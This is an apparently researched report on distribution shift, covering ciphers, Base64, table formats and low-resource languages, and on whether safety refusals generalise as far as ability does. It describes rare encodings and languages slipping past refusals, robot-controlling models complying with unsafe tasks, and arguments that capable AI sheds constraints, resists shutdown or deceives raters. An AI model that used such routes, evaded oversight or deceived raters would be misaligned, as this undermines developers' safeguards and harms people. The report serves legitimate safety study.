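# Rare input formats and low-resource languages as distribution shift for language models

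## Background: which inputs are still rare for a model trained on the web

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the words so far. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web, and people then use it on their own text. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes it in general form as a test distribution *q* that differs from the training distribution *p*, and gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles that then has to translate social media comments.

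In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same. In a concept shift, the right output changes too. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a disapproving word that becomes slang for something good. Translating a question into Swahili or rewriting it in a cipher is a covariate shift, because the correct answer stays the same.

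### The argument from web-scale training

Distribution shift was easy to find for a system that learned one task from one modest dataset, but it is less obvious that any ordinary input is new to a model trained on much of the public web. Runtian Zhai makes this argument in the thesis *Contextures* (2025), which divides covariate shift into two kinds. In domain generalisation, the inputs in use may include some that could never have occurred in training. In subpopulation shift, every input that occurs in use could also have occurred in training, and only the frequencies differ. Formally, if *P* is the training distribution and *Q* is the distribution in use, then *P(A)* = 0 implies *Q(A)* = 0 for every set of inputs *A*. Zhai argues that studying subpopulation shift is enough for foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many later uses), mainly because the pretraining set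 is so large that a test input is very unlikely to be absent from it.

The same chapter describes generalisation under shift as extremely hard in both theory and practice, and Zhai does not conclude that the problem has gone away. Under this argument, the concern becomes inputs the model saw too rarely rather than inputs it never saw.

A bolder version of this view is that scaling will solve the remaining problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, list this as the first objection to their own position. They agree that larger models do better on many shifted inputs, but argue that returns diminish on the kinds of shift that matter most in practice, and that no amount of training supplies facts that postdate it. The second argument is sound but doesn't apply to ciphers or Amharic, which are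 older than any model. The first would apply, but their only evidence is that models still hallucinate. We therefore have to measure whether scaling is enough for rare formats and languages.

It is hard to measure which inputs are rare because developers seldom disclose what they trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that pretraining widens coverage but also makes that coverage harder to determine, so a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, found that studies which test a pretrained model directly often assume a shift between pretraining and test data without checking for one.

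### Why frequency still matters

The best public stand-in for the undisclosed data is the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that repeatedly copies a large part of the web. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically compiled table of the archive's language statistics for a slightly earlier 2026 crawl, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages and Amharic at 0.0046%. If those shares held in October, the crawl contains roughly 274,000 pages in Gujarati and 99,000 in Amharic, too many to call either language unseen.

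It is still rare in the sense that counts for training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss (its prediction error),

L = Σ P(x) · ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is the loss on input *x* and *P(x)* is how often *x* turns up in the training data. Suppose a developer trained on the crawl as it stands, and the model's loss on Amharic were a full unit worse than on everything else. The average would rise by 0.000046, far too little to stand out on a training curve. For someone who writes only in Amharic, the average loss rises by the whole unit. Nothing in the objective pushes back against that difference, because the objective weights errors by *P* and the user experiences them by *Q*.

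In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected update from a fact is proportional to the fact's probability in the corpus. Common material therefore updates the model in a consistent direction, while rare material produces occasional, noisy updates that later ones often overwrite. Consistent with this, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked when a model learned each token during training and found that it learned frequent tokens early and rare ones substantially later.

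How well a model learns a rare word can also depend on the size of the training corpus, not just on how often the word occurs. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small language models on rare words after training them on either 10 million or 100 million words. On average, models trained on the larger corpus had learned its rare words better than models trained on the smaller one had learned words that occurred equally often there. The likely reason is that a model with more text around a rare word gets better at using context. This is the best support for the argument from scale, because it means that data can help a model learn a rare item without containing it. An experiment of this size can't settle how far the benefit extends to whole languages or to ciphers.

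### Four kinds of rare input

An **encoding** rewrites the characters of a text by a reversible rule, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. Base64, which programs use to pass data through channels built for plain text, turns "good morning" into `Z29vZCBtb3JuaW5n`. Letter-shift ciphers and look-alike Unicode characters are also encodings.

Language models receive tables as text with markup. A row of a bus timetable might be written as `| Lima | 09:40 |` in Markdown, which is common in software documentation, or as `Lima & 09:40 \\` in LaTeX, which mathematicians use for typesetting. The same row could also be written in HTML or JSON. All four versions contain the same facts, but they differ in how often facts of that kind appear in that format in the model's training data.

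**Code-mixed text** combines two or more languages within a sentence or message, as in "Kal meeting hai, please time pe aana", which is Hindi and English for "There's a meeting tomorrow, please come on time". The Hindi in this example is also romanised, or written in Latin letters instead of its usual Devanagari script. Millions of people write this way on their phones. Badhe and colleagues say code-mixed text is difficult because the combination is rare, since a model may handle both languages well but have seen little text that switches between them.

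The last kind is text in a **low-resource language**, one with little digital text available for training. An example is the Swahili question "Basi la kwenda Mombasa linaondoka saa ngapi?" ("What time does the bus to Mombasa leave?").

Rare inputs usually differ from common ones in more than one way. A Swahili test set may differ from its English counterpart in topic, formality or translation quality as well as language. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that standard corrections for distribution shift deal only with observed differences. That is a good reason to prefer experiments that hold the content fixed and change only the form.

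### Resource tiers

"Low-resource" needs a number. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, as a proxy for training mixtures that developers usually keep to themselves:

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in their study |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
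| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The tiers rank languages by amount of text rather than number of speakers, which is why Hindi falls below Dutch. Common Crawl identifies languages with an automatic detector that recognizes 160 languages and can report up to three per page, but Keenable's shares count only the first one reported. A page that mixes Hindi and English therefore adds to the share of only one of them, and a language outside the 160 has no share. Developers also filter the archive before they train on it, which can raise or lower a language's share of the training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found steady drift over the years in the topics, syntax and document lengths of corpora built from Common Crawl, so a language near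 a tier boundary may move to a different tier.

Studies use different cutoffs for "low-resource", so a language classed as medium-resource in one can be classed as low-resource in another. Comparing two studies' results for "low-resource languages" requires checking which languages each study tested.

### How a tokeniser splits English and Gujarati

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How LLMs read* (2026) says tokens can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. In byte-pair encoding, the common method, the developer starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this many thousands of times. Strings that are frequent in the sample become single tokens. If the sample is mostly English,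 "language" becomes a single token, but its Gujarati equivalent probably doesn't.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, using the company's previous tokeniser and the one it introduced with GPT-4o. The greeting introduces the model by name as a new kind of language model and includes a pleasantry about meeting the reader.

| Language | Previous tokeniser | GPT-4o tokeniser |
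|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 |

The English greeting has 82 characters, so the previous tokeniser packed about three of them into each token. The Gujarati greeting has 91 characters, counting vowel signs separately, but came out as 145 tokens, so some tokens must have held only part of a letter. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses three bytes for each Gujarati letter, and if the tokeniser never learned to merge those bytes, the letter stays split across tokens. Encoded text is broken up in a similar way, since no part of `Z29vZCBtb3JuaW5n` matches an English word.

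Longer sequences take more computation to process and fill more of a model's limited context window. According to Badhe and colleagues, they also hinder learning, because the statistical signal for one word is spread over many fragments that also appear in unrelated words.

The new tokeniser closed most of this gap for Gujarati, from 5.4 times the English count to about 1.4 times. Other languages gained less. Microsoft compared Indian languages and found that switching from GPT-4's tokeniser to GPT-4o's cut the token count by 79% for Malayalam and 38% for Kashmiri, but left it unchanged for Manipuri. The Gujarati figures also come from a single greeting, which is a small sample. Under the previous tokeniser, Italian needed only 1.3 times as many tokens as English for that greeting, while *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) gives about 1.6 times for Italian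 with GPT-4's tokeniser, and 2.6 times for Bulgarian.

A tokeniser that encodes Gujarati in fewer tokens doesn't necessarily improve a model's understanding of the language, because it adds no Gujarati to the training data. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that once a vocabulary has about 24,000 entries, every common word is already a single token, and that further growth mainly lowers the model's uncertainty about common words, with little benefit for rare ones.

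### Pretraining, safety training and refusal

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in the web-sized collection. The correct token is already in the text, so developers can use enormous amounts of text without labelling it. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but does not consistently help users or decline their requests.

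Developers instil those habits afterwards. They train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually on preferences. In preference training, people or other models compare candidate responses, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training steers the language model towards responses that this separate model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A response that declines a request is called a refusal.

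Safety data are much scarcer than pretraining data because someone has to think of each request and write or judge each response, in a language they know well enough to tell a dangerous answer from a clumsy one. Badhe and colleagues describe the preference data as small and heavily biased towards common inputs. Developers rarely publish the split by language, so the exact English share is unknown, but English is the most common language on the web. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish and German at about 6% each. Aziz and colleagues note that earlier proposals for improving safety in low-resource languages typically transfer a stronger signal from English or another high-resource language, which also suggests that safety data are concentrated in those languages.

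When a model is trained in several stages, an input can be common in the data for one stage but rare in the data for another. Wang and colleagues therefore define an input as out of distribution for stage *k* if its probability under that stage's data distribution falls below some threshold. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which pretraining may well have covered but instruction training may not have. The model then fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge to carry it out.

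A model could have seen tens of thousands of pages of Amharic in pretraining but few or no Amharic examples in safety training, so Amharic requests could still be rare inputs as far as refusal is concerned. The hypothesis of mismatched generalisation starts from that possibility. Broad pretraining would not necessarily make up for the missing examples. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* compared fine-tuned pretrained models with models trained from scratch, and concluded that pretraining helps where a model extrapolates poorly but not where the training data are biased. Safety examples almost entirely in English prose might well count as biased data.

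### Measuring refusal

The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. This rate and the refusal rate can add up to less than 100%, because a model can also misread a request and produce something irrelevant or garbled, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. This happens often on rare inputs.

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless requests, which resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording but which a model should answer. Aziz and colleagues call this quantity refusal selectivity. To see why this measure is needed, suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests in English, then sends the same requests in two other languages, A and B.

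| | Harmful: refused | Harmful: answered harmfully | Harmful: neither | Harmless: refused | Harm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 85 |
| Language A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 80 | 10 |
| Language B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 38 |

In language A, the model's refusals depend more on the unfamiliar language than on what is asked, since it also refuses 80 of the harmless requests. Measuring only refusals of harmful requests would miss this and make safety training appear to have carried over perfectly. The case is plausible, because Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that heavily tuned models extend their refusals to obscure but harmless questions.

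In language B the refusal rate has fallen by more than half, but the unsafe response rate is only 15% because the model gave no usable answer to 45 of the harmful requests. A later model that knows language B better but refuses at the same rate could be more dangerous, because it could give harmful answers to many of those 45 requests.

The harm gap can also mislead on its own. A model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones has a gap of 38 points, and so does a model that refuses 98% and 60%, but the two would need opposite fixes. A study has to report both refusal rates along with the gap, and also the unsafe response rate if it is meant to assess danger.

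## Theory: why ability might reach further than refusal

By early 2023, chatbots refused most openly harmful requests in plain English, but users kept finding odd phrasings that got past the refusals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails to carry over to inputs that the model can otherwise handle. Rare formats and languages fall under the second explanation.

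The two more capable models tested, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, answered some harmful requests in encoded form that they refused in plain text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand the encoding. All three models are now several generations old, so these results aren't a guide to current models.

### Mismatched generalisation, premise by premise

The hypothesis starts from the fact that pretraining data are broader than safety data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could only confirm their hypotheses indirectly because the models were proprietary.

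One hypothesis is that a model picks up many abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. A model that has read enough Base64 or Swahili on the web can follow an instruction in it, even if its safety training had no examples in either. Let *C* be the set of inputs that a model understands well enough to act on, and *R* the set of inputs on which it reliably refuses what it should. Under this hypothesis, *C* contains inputs outside *R*, and the model answers those without regard to safety.

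The difference in data doesn't establish this by itself, because refusal may generalise too, and *R* can be much larger than the set of inputs in the safety data. The hypothesis also requires that refusal generalise less far than the ability to follow instructions. This is the weakest step in the argument, because developers also teach instruction-following after pretraining. If their examples are mostly English prose, an instruction in Base64 is already far from them, so narrow data can't fully explain why instruction-following carries over and refusal doesn't. Pretraining probably supports instruction-following much more than refusal, since on the web an answer usually follows a question and a refusal seldom does.

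*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes the underlying problem in general terms. For any condition *E* that holds throughout training but not in use, call a response "saferous" if it is safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example of a safe response is also an example of a saferous one, so the examples can't determine which one a model learns. If *E* is "the request is in ordinary English prose", a model that has learned to refuse all harmful requests behaves the same on every example in the safety data as a model that has learned to refuse only those in ordinary English prose.

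The same argument applies to abilities. Someone could define a kind of arithmetic that is correct only in English, yet models still add correctly in French. Because of this ambiguity, safety data don't guarantee refusal on rare inputs, but refusal won't necessarily fail there either. Whether it does depends on which rule models tend to learn in training, which only experiments can determine.

### The wider dispute: do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

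Mismatched generalisation resembles a broader claim that, in much more powerful AI, capabilities generalise further than alignment. Capabilities are what a system can do, and alignment is how well its goals match what its developers intend. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI system will eventually generalise so far beyond its training that it masters fields like physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will fail at the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

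Soares's main reason is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately and plan well, because the same logic underlies all of them. A system that has learned those lessons can use them for almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers intended. Soares adds that a capable system has an incentive to shed its developers' constraints, since a system that lets people switch it off will usually achieve less of its goal. His analogy is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them appetites rather than that aim, and people invented condoms once they were clever enough.

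*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives a version that depends less on a sudden leap. If training has left a model with a false hunch that the answers to logarithm problems start with the digit 2, the model will sooner or later use the hunch in a calculation that fails, and can then trace the mistake and fix it. If training meant to make a model kind has also taught it to make people dependent on it, no program crashes as a result, and the model will remove the trait only if its existing values already favour doing so. Mistakes in values therefore tend to remain after mistakes in ability have been repaired.

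A commenter on Ramana Kumar's 2022 post *Will capabilities generalise more?* objected that preference training corrects a model's values just as facts correct its beliefs, because both work through a loss function. The reply was that a loss function corrects a model only towards whatever the loss measures, and that a model can also earn high ratings by deceiving its raters.

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He notes that reward models, which do the scoring in preference training, work well even though they are often just a small component on top of a large language model. This suggests that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is likewise easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a language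 model learns a good deal about them in pretraining with almost no extra effort. A system that is unsure whether something is good can also assume that it's bad and usually lose little, but there is no similar default for getting things done.

Some of the best recent evidence for Millidge's side comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave a model reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This model did better than one given the same amount of standard training on 44 of 53 independently built tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When all of the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.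 But the experiment varied the topics in the training data rather than the language or format, and it targeted broad traits more than refusals.

Steven Byrnes points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that the two sides partly have different systems in mind. If people stay involved at every step, their judgement can keep up with what the AI discovers, because people can easily have opinions about things they can't do. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If an AI instead makes discoveries on its own for a long time, it will arrive at options that nobody considered while training it, and nothing there will correct its values the way facts will still correct its beliefs. Byrnes expects such systems eventually and leans towards pessimism.

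### Which of these reasons apply to refusals

A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Amharic may only have a habit of refusing that doesn't extend to Amharic. It doesn't necessarily have different goals in that language. Soares's arguments about evolution and about shedding constraints concern goals, so they give no reason to expect such gaps in refusal. He also predicts that models will improve on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, and thinks this improvement will create a false sense of security. Byrnes says outright that observing today's models can't settle the matter. Refusal rates in Swahili or Base64, whether high or low, therefore don't test the sharp left turn hypothesis.

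The argument about feedback does apply. Pretraining on Amharic text penalises a model for predicting it badly. Safety training penalises a missing refusal in Amharic only if the data includes a harmful Amharic request and someone marks down the answer. Training therefore improves comprehension wherever there is text, but directly corrects refusal only where there are safety examples. The worry about deceiving raters matters less here, because a rater who reads Amharic can easily see whether the model declined.

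Several of Millidge's reasons also apply, and they count against mismatched generalisation. If judging is easier than doing, a model with weak Amharic should recognise that a request is about weapons well before it can give any useful help with them. There would then be few inputs on which a model could do harm without being able to recognise it. And if refusal is a simple function of the model's internal representation of a request, and that representation is much the same in every language, the model should refuse harmful requests in any language it understands.

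But a model could recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway, so Millidge's argument depends on the model both judging harm well and refusing when it finds harm. His point about assuming the worst is also better read as advice to designers than as a description of trained models. If training did instil that caution, models would refuse unfamiliar inputs, including harmless ones.

### Four outcomes on a rare input

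Suppose a tester writes a harmful request and a matched harmless one in the same rare format and sends both to a model. Leaving aside odd mixtures, the pair has four possible outcomes. The last column shows how much each outcome adds to the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones.

| Outcome | On the harmful request, the model | On the harmless request, the model | Adds to the harm gap |
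|---|---|---|---|
| Selective refusal | understands and refuses | understands and answers | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Harmful compliance | understands and answers | understands and answers | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Misunderstanding | gives an irrelevant reply | gives an irrelevant reply | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Blanket refusal | refuses | refuses | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Averaged over many pairs, the harm gap is the share of pairs that end in selective refusal. When the gap falls, that share has shrunk, but the gap doesn't show which of the other outcomes has replaced it.

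Only harmful compliance supports mismatched generalisation, because the hypothesis requires that ability carries over and refusal doesn't. When a model misunderstands a request, its ability hasn't carried over either, and when it refuses every request, its refusal has carried over too far.

As an example, take a model that refuses selectively on all 100 pairs in English but on only 40 of them in some rare format. The remaining 60 could all go the same way:

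| Outcome for the other 60 pairs | Harmful: refusals | Harmful: harmful answers | Harmless: correct answers | Harm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Misunderstanding | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Blanket refusal | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The harm gap falls by 60 points in every row, but only the first row supports the hypothesis, because the unsafe response rate rises while harmless answers stay correct. Refusals of harmful requests are identical in the first two rows, so they can't settle the question alone. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also tests models on pairs of harmful and harmless requests that lie close to the boundary between the two.

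Wei and colleagues used a similar design in 2023. They labelled each response as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear, with "unclear" including cases where the model hadn't understood. They also put one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", through every kind of prompt they tested. Under two role-play prompts, Claude v1.3 refused all 32 harmful requests, but it also refused the harmless question, so this was blanket refusal rather than evidence of good safety.

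One easy question is a weak control, however, because a model may solve a short riddle in a cipher and still lose track of a longer request. Wei and colleagues also didn't grade the harmful answers for accuracy, although they had the impression that the answers were often accurate. So some of what they counted as harmful compliance may have been useless to anyone who wanted to do harm.

Misunderstanding and harmful compliance can be hard to tell apart even in current models. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models a set of unsafe tasks, first as text and then with the model controlling a robot. Refusals fell from 73% to between 18% and 25%, even when the prompt listed the objects on the table. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to safety training that doesn't generalise from text to action. But in the transcripts they read from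 the physical robot, where the models had to identify the objects from camera images, the most common problem was misunderstanding, in which a model mistook an object for something else and never noticed the danger.

Other runs were plainly harmful compliance. GPT-5.6 Sol refused one task every time it was given as text, but in simulation it correctly named the object at risk and went ahead in every trial. Some runs fell between these cases. The model identified an object but didn't work out why handling it was dangerous, although the same models mention the danger when asked in text. By Wei and colleagues' definition, these runs support the hypothesis, since the model could attempt the task and did so without considering safety. But more refusal training might not help if the model doesn't recognize the hazard.

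### What each theory predicts

| | Models grow, safety data stay the same | Safety data widen to include the rare input |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Misunderstanding gives way to harmful compliance | Harmful compliance falls, mainly on inputs close to the new examples |
| Alignment generalises further | Misunderstanding gives way to selective refusal | Little changes, because refusal has already arrived |
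| Sharp left turn | No specific prediction for current models | No specific prediction for current models |

The prediction about growth comes from an argument against relying on scale for safety. A larger model learns to read inputs that a smaller one couldn't, but its refusals may not spread to them as fast, so refusal can be missing in each newly learned format or language. Wei and colleagues, who made this argument, concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity". For example, a separate filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

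If mismatched generalisation is right, the unsafe response rate should be highest for moderately rare languages, which are common enough for the model to understand but too rare for the safety data to cover. The rarest languages should look fairly safe, because the model can't do much in them, and should become less safe as models learn them. Millidge's argument implies no such peak, because refusal should improve along with comprehension. Before that, the model may go through a period of refusing everything while it still can't reliably interpret the text.

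*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes between widening safety data with new types of decision and widening it with new contexts for decisions. Translating existing safety examples into Amharic adds a context but no new types of decision. Adding contexts is the right remedy for mismatched generalisation, but the data has to cover each context that matters, and there are a great many languages and possible encodings.

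Safety training in a low-resource language can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such refusals to harmless cues inside harmful training examples. The model learns to refuse when it sees these cues, and the harmless examples in its training don't correct this because they lack the same cues. In the paper's tests, the harmless questions that models refused resembled these cues more closely than the ones they answered did. If a developer adds harmful requests in Amharic without matching harmless ones, Amharic itself could become such a cue. The unsafe response rate would then fall, which would look like success, even though the model was also refusing ordinary questions in Amharic.

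Successive releases from one company are a poor test of these predictions, because a new model usually has both broader abilities and more safety training than the last. Suppose the new model gives unsafe responses in Swahili less often than the last one did. Mismatched generalisation explains the drop if the developer added Swahili safety examples, and Millidge's argument explains it if not. Developers rarely publish that information, so telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that keeps the pretrained model fixed and changes only the safety data.

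## Controlled experiments: the same content in another encoding or table format

To measure what an unusual written form costs a model, an experimenter can take questions with known answers, write each one in two forms, and give both versions to the same model. For *n* questions, the effect of the form is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

where aᵢ is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in form A and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the same for form B. Because the content, the question and the grading stay fixed, the difference must come from the form.

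The design shows that form matters, but not why. Rewriting a Markdown table in HTML changes how common the format is in the training data, but it also makes the table longer and adds markup for merged cells, so a change in accuracy can't be attributed to rarity alone. An average can also hide changes on individual questions, since Δ is zero if a model gets ten questions right only in the first format and ten others right only in the second.

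### Letter-shift ciphers

A letter-shift cipher replaces each letter with the one *k* places later in the alphabet, going back to *a* after *z*. If *a* is 0 and *z* is 25, a plain letter *p* becomes

c = (p + k) mod 26,

and subtracting *k* recovers it. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl", and a shift of 12 turns it into "efmk". The procedure is the same, but the first cipher is far commoner online, because people on message boards have long used it under the name rot-13. Comparing shifts therefore changes rarity and very little else.

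*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers counted examples of each cipher shift in C4, a large public collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, and Julius Caesar used 3. They had both models decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt named the shift and included an example sentence with its encoded version, so the models didn't have to guess the rule.

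| Shift | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | under 3% |

GPT-3.5 scored 21% at a shift of 13 and 0% at every other shift. Difficulty can't explain these results, because a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3.

When GPT-4 failed to decode a sentence, it could still produce fluent English. Given a sentence at a shift of 8 that should have decoded to a remark about "another reason", it wrote "Say what you, think and then be silent." This was a plausible sentence, but not a decoding of the one in the prompt. The same tendency appeared with the common cipher, a shift of 13. Accuracy was 51% when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% when it was unlikely, although the letter-by-letter rule is equally easy to apply to both. Rare content can therefore reduce a model's accuracy beyond the loss caused by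 a rare encoding.

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4. This result fits the frequency explanation less well. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training data may have had a different mix of documents from C4, since rot-13 appears mostly on forums while the smaller shifts appear mostly in explanations of how ciphers work. If the kind of document matters too, the number of examples is only a rough guide to what a model will learn.

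The same paper controls for the possibility that rare tasks are just harder. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, C4 mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on descending and 82% on ascending, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

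An experiment with Pig Latin measured reading and writing separately. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay". GPT-4 wrote it correctly 39% of the time, compared with 13% for an invented version that adds "-uv". The experiment also compared five variants that differ only in the syllable they add to words starting with a vowel. Writing accuracy broadly followed how often each variant occurred online, but reading accuracy showed no significant difference, since a model only has to remove an unfamiliar ending to read the word.

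### What reasoning and code tools change

The cipher scores describe models from 2023. A model that reasons step by step would probably do better on rare shifts. In another test from *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 joined the first letters of a list of words correctly 76% of the time, but the second letters 3% of the time. Earlier work had found that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, substantially improved accuracy on a similar task, and the paper suggests it might help on this one too.

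Writing out the steps breaks a rare task into common ones. A model may never have encountered "efmk" as a code for "stay", but it can count back 12 places in the alphabet from each letter. Accuracy may still depend on the sentence's length, because each letter is another chance for error, and on how predictable the sentence is.

A code tool removes most of that problem. A program that computes (c − k) mod 26 works as well for a shift of 12 as for 13, and if the shift is unknown, it can try all 25. Most programming languages also include a Base64 decoder. Rarity could still affect whether the model recognizes that a string is encoded and uses the tool to decode it. GPT-4's 2% at a shift of 2 is best read as a measure of what it had learned from text, not as a limit on what a current model with a code tool can decode.

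### How a table becomes text

Take a small bus timetable in which one heading, "Departure", covers two columns. In HTML it could look like this:

```
<table>
<tr><th rowspan="2">City</th><th colspan="2">Departure</th></tr>
<tr><th>Weekdays</th><th>Sundays</th></tr>
<tr><td>Lima</td><td>09:40</td><td>11:15</td></tr>
<tr><td>Cusco</td><td>07:30</td><td>08:00</td></tr>
</table>
```

In Markdown:

```
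| City  | Departure |         |
|-------|-----------|---------|
|       | Weekdays  | Sundays |
| Lima  | 09:40     | 11:15   |
| Cusco | 07:30     | 08:00   |
```

And in JSON:

```
[{"City": "Lima",  "Departure": {"Weekdays": "09:40", "Sundays": "11:15"}},
 {"City": "Cusco", "Departure": {"Weekdays": "07:30", "Sundays": "08:00"}}]
```

A model receives each version as a single sequence of tokens, which keeps cells in the same row close together but separates cells in the same column. On paper, 09:40 is directly above 07:30, but in the Markdown and HTML versions another time and a city name come between them. In a table with 50 columns, 49 other cells would come between them. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TABQAWORLD* that this distortion makes models misjudge rows and columns.

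In HTML, the attribute `colspan="2"` records that the merged heading "Departure" covers two columns. Standard Markdown has no equivalent, so the third column has an empty heading, and "Weekdays" and "Sundays" look like data. To find the Sunday bus to Cusco, a model has to infer that the first data row is a second row of headings. JSON puts the labels next to every value, which makes lookup easy but repeats the headings for every row.

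### Six formats and five models

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, wrote 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats and put 4,356 questions about them to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, three times each. They invented one of the formats, LTEM, which is Markdown with a few extra symbols, such as `<<` for a cell that continues the one on its left.

| Format | Exact answers | Tokens per table |
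|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3% | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2% | 392 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0% | 215 |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 217 |
| CSV | 80.8% | 149 |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 227 |

Five of the six formats score within half a point of each other. LaTeX scores 3.5 points below HTML, which looks like the expected penalty for a format used mostly by academics.

However, one model, Qwen3-235B, accounts for about 84% of LaTeX's total deficit relative to LTEM. Without it, the average gap would be about 0.7 points. Over the three runs, Qwen3-235B answered 2,377 questions correctly in LTEM but wrongly in LaTeX, and 398 the other way round, a net loss of about 15 points. GPT-5 lost 0.8 points by the same calculation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant difference.

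Some of the deficit may come from how answers were formatted rather than from misreading. LaTeX tables led to many more responses that the grading software couldn't process, which Kim and colleagues attribute mainly to formatting and parsing failures. When they compared only the numbers in the answers, LaTeX scored 93.3% and HTML 94.5%. One possible cause is that LaTeX writes a percentage as `45\%`. A model that copies the backslash into its answer would fail an exact match even if it had read the table correctly.

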